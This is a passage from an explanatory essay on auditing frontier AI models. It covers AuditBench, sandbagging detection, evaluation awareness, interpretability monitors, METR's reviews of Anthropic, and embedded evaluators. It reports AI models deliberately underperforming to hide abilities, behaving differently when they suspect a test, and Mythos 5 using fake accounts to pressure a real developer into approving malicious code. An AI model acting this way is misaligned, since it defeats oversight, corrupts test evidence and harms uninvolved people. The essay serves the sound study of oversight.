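As in Basili and Selby's experiment, different methods found different faults. One tool gave the agent transcripts from a set of ready-made audit conversations. The agent did slightly worse overall with this tool than with ordinary chat, but it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat.

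Even the best tool failed 42% of the time on AuditBench, and the task was easier than a real audit because the agent had ten guesses and every model had a hidden behaviour. A real auditor doesn't know whether a model has one, so they must also avoid false alarms, which AuditBench doesn't measure.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) deals with that problem by including honest models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team trained some models to do this, and another team had to identify them without knowing the training methods. The testers could not compare the suspect models with one another, because the exercise was meant to imitate an audit of a single model, but they could compare each with a weaker model they knew to be honest.

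The testers could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models, which deliberately underperformed, from honest ones. Black-box tests failed because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated weaker models, and a deliberate wrong answer can be identical to one from a model that lacks the ability. Retraining on a correct solution brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

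### Models that suspect a test

Planted faults stay the same while people look for them, but a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Recent models often do suspect this, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model would act against its developers' or users' wishes.

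A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. But if it suspects a test 96% of the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does, only about 12 of every 300 clean tests count as evidence. Auditors also need to compare the 96% with the rate in ordinary use, because a model that suspects a test almost as often during real work can't use its suspicion to tell the two apart.

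Anthropic's own figure, 43%, counts only cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a second AI then scored whether this had happened. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

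A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve malicious code.

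Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations for AISI's study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because the model may reason the same way when the people are real.

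Passing a test is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it used to be, though a failure is still informative. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. The scores alone can't settle this, because either could produce the same good result.

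*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that auditors should look inside a model for signs that it can tell when it is being tested. They would record its internal activity in tests and in normal use, and train a simple program to tell the two apart. If the program did better than chance, the model would have information that it could use to behave differently in tests, whatever its answers looked like. The paper presents the method as an addition to black-box tests, which are still needed to find failures. A model may carry the information without acting on it, so an auditor would also have to change that part of its activity and see whether its behaviour changed.

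### What looking inside can do

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, once hoped to explain fully how a network produces its answers. That would have been the closest thing to reading ordinary code. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from that goal. Jack Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proved difficult, and that the team would focus on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

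Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has worked better. In one version, researchers record the activity at one word and pass it to a second model trained to describe such activity in a sentence. The description might mention a fictional test even though the first model's answer doesn't. In AuditBench, a tool of this kind was one of the two strongest white-box tools and did better than ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

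Anthropic now bases monitors of its deployed models on similar tools, but Lindsey's team does not think them reliable enough to be the main defence. A translation is a model's output, so it can be fluent but wrong. Researchers can estimate how often that happens by testing the tools on planted behaviours, although nobody knows how closely these resemble behaviours that arise by accident.

Inspection of this kind gives an auditor leads. If the translation of a model's activity mentions hiding something, the auditor can design a test to find out what. A translation that mentions nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the moments someone recorded and the tool may have missed something important. It doesn't justify the confidence an engineer gets from reading every line of a short sterilizer program.

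### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is in effect an assurance case. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, makes eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unknown and severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably stop many kinds of harm before they became catastrophic. Some claims rest on smaller ones. For example, Anthropic argues partly from its experience with earlier models. The same kind of evidence misled AECL and the Nimrod's engineers when their products had changed.

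Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its case, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, but that review can hardly be considered independent.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

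That reason for agreement may not last. A weak motor can prevent an infusion pump from delivering a fatal dose whatever its software does, but fitting a stronger motor removes that protection. Similarly, if a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, each more capable model needs a new argument that it is safe.

METR could not confirm that the models were free of dangerous aims. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

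This was a limited audit. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

METR had much better access when it studied another risk, that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on computing, staff and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates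 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

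Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's report on Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. The public has to decide whether to trust METR's judgement, much as the FAA decides which engineers to trust.

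### Evaluators inside the companies

By autumn 2026, several evaluators wanted to work inside AI companies all the time. Apollo Research, one such evaluator, gives its reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders usually tested a model just before its release, but the company may already have used it internally for months and given it access to valuable systems. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every use. And because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, tests of the finished model are less informative.

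In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff what it calls employee-like access. They have company equipment and desks in its offices, and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without the company's approval, although Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. METR is in a stronger position than when it reviewed the misalignment section, because Anthropic could have suppressed that review.

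Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in how tests go wrong and to hold no shares in the company. It says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each with an agreed subject. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

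Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They plan to look at training, tests and internal use, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo considers it essential to be allowed to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's own alignment tests and how well they capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is therefore auditing the tests more than the model, which is useful if outsiders are going to rely on OpenAI's results.

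OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI ran the pilot voluntarily, but he also thought it fell short of the promise. An agreed scope matters because an employee can follow a worrying sign into another department, while an assessor with a fixed subject may have to ask permission.

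Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that even Anthropic's arrangement with METR means much, arguing that METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic.

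Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have government authority. METR can publish a worrying conclusion but can't stop a release. The comparison with aviation is less one-sided on independence, since METR took no money for its largest assessment, whereas the FAA relies on reviewers whom manufacturers pay. But federal law now protects many of those reviewers from interference, while METR's only protection is an agreement with the company it is examining.

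Auditors also need good methods, not just access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Only an evaluator with the same access could repeat an assessment based on confidential interviews and redacted data. METR now works inside both companies, but neither company has announced that two teams will independently assess the same question.

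### Proposals for audit institutions

Other industries have faced these problems for longer. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health, and found five features that vary among them:

- who chooses what to audit, and how widely the auditor may look
- how independent the auditor is, including who selects and pays it
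- what access and legal protection the auditor has
- what qualifications and methods auditors must use
- what has to happen after the audit, such as publication

The autumn 2026 arrangements are strongest on access, and METR's work at Anthropic also does fairly well on payment and publication. But the companies choose their evaluators and are not required to act on a bad result, and there are no agreed qualifications or methods.

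O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, audited HireVue, a maker of hiring software. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts of that audit as an example of what can happen when the company controls publication. An audit can also miss important problems if its standards are poor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran independent, repeatable tests of face recognition software for years, but did not measure how accuracy varied by race until outside researchers published a study of the problem. The institute then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

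They therefore want a system in which many kinds of outsiders take part, including people affected by AI systems. This helps with problems like misidentification by face recognition, where the people misidentified know things that the testers don't. It is harder to apply to confidential research inside a frontier company, where every additional auditor increases the risk of a leak. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their tests through a controlled connection or in a secure room, so they can study a model without being able to copy it.

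Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent body to set and revise the rules for audits because they think fixed standards go out of date too quickly. ChatGPT's underlying models and abilities changed several times within two years, and a standard written for the first version would have missed most of the later risks. Fixed tests also leak. OpenAI had access to many questions and answers from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, before that access was publicly known. A board could replace tests as they became known and add new ones as models changed.

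Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine how a model was made, not only the finished model. Someone may have tampered with the training data in a way that leaves no visible trace in the model, so an auditor has to check where the data came from. The researchers compare this with medicines and nuclear power, where they say nobody can judge safety from the final result alone. The comparison is fair for contaminated bottles of intravenous fluid, which tests of small samples usually missed, but less so for whether a medicine works, since regulators decide that largely from trials in patients. Output tests and process checks are useful for different questions about a drug, and probably about a model too.

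The committee that revised DO-178 took six years and still could not agree on why many of the standard's objectives were in it. An AI board would need to work much faster, on a subject where experts agree less. Its members would also need to know what happens inside frontier companies, but many people with that knowledge work at those companies or have friends who do.

Manheim and colleagues point out that audit standards don't necessarily imply regulation. A company could therefore ignore the board, or follow its standards only when it expected good results. Investors or large customers might insist on an audit, as investors do with company accounts, but otherwise a government would have to require one.
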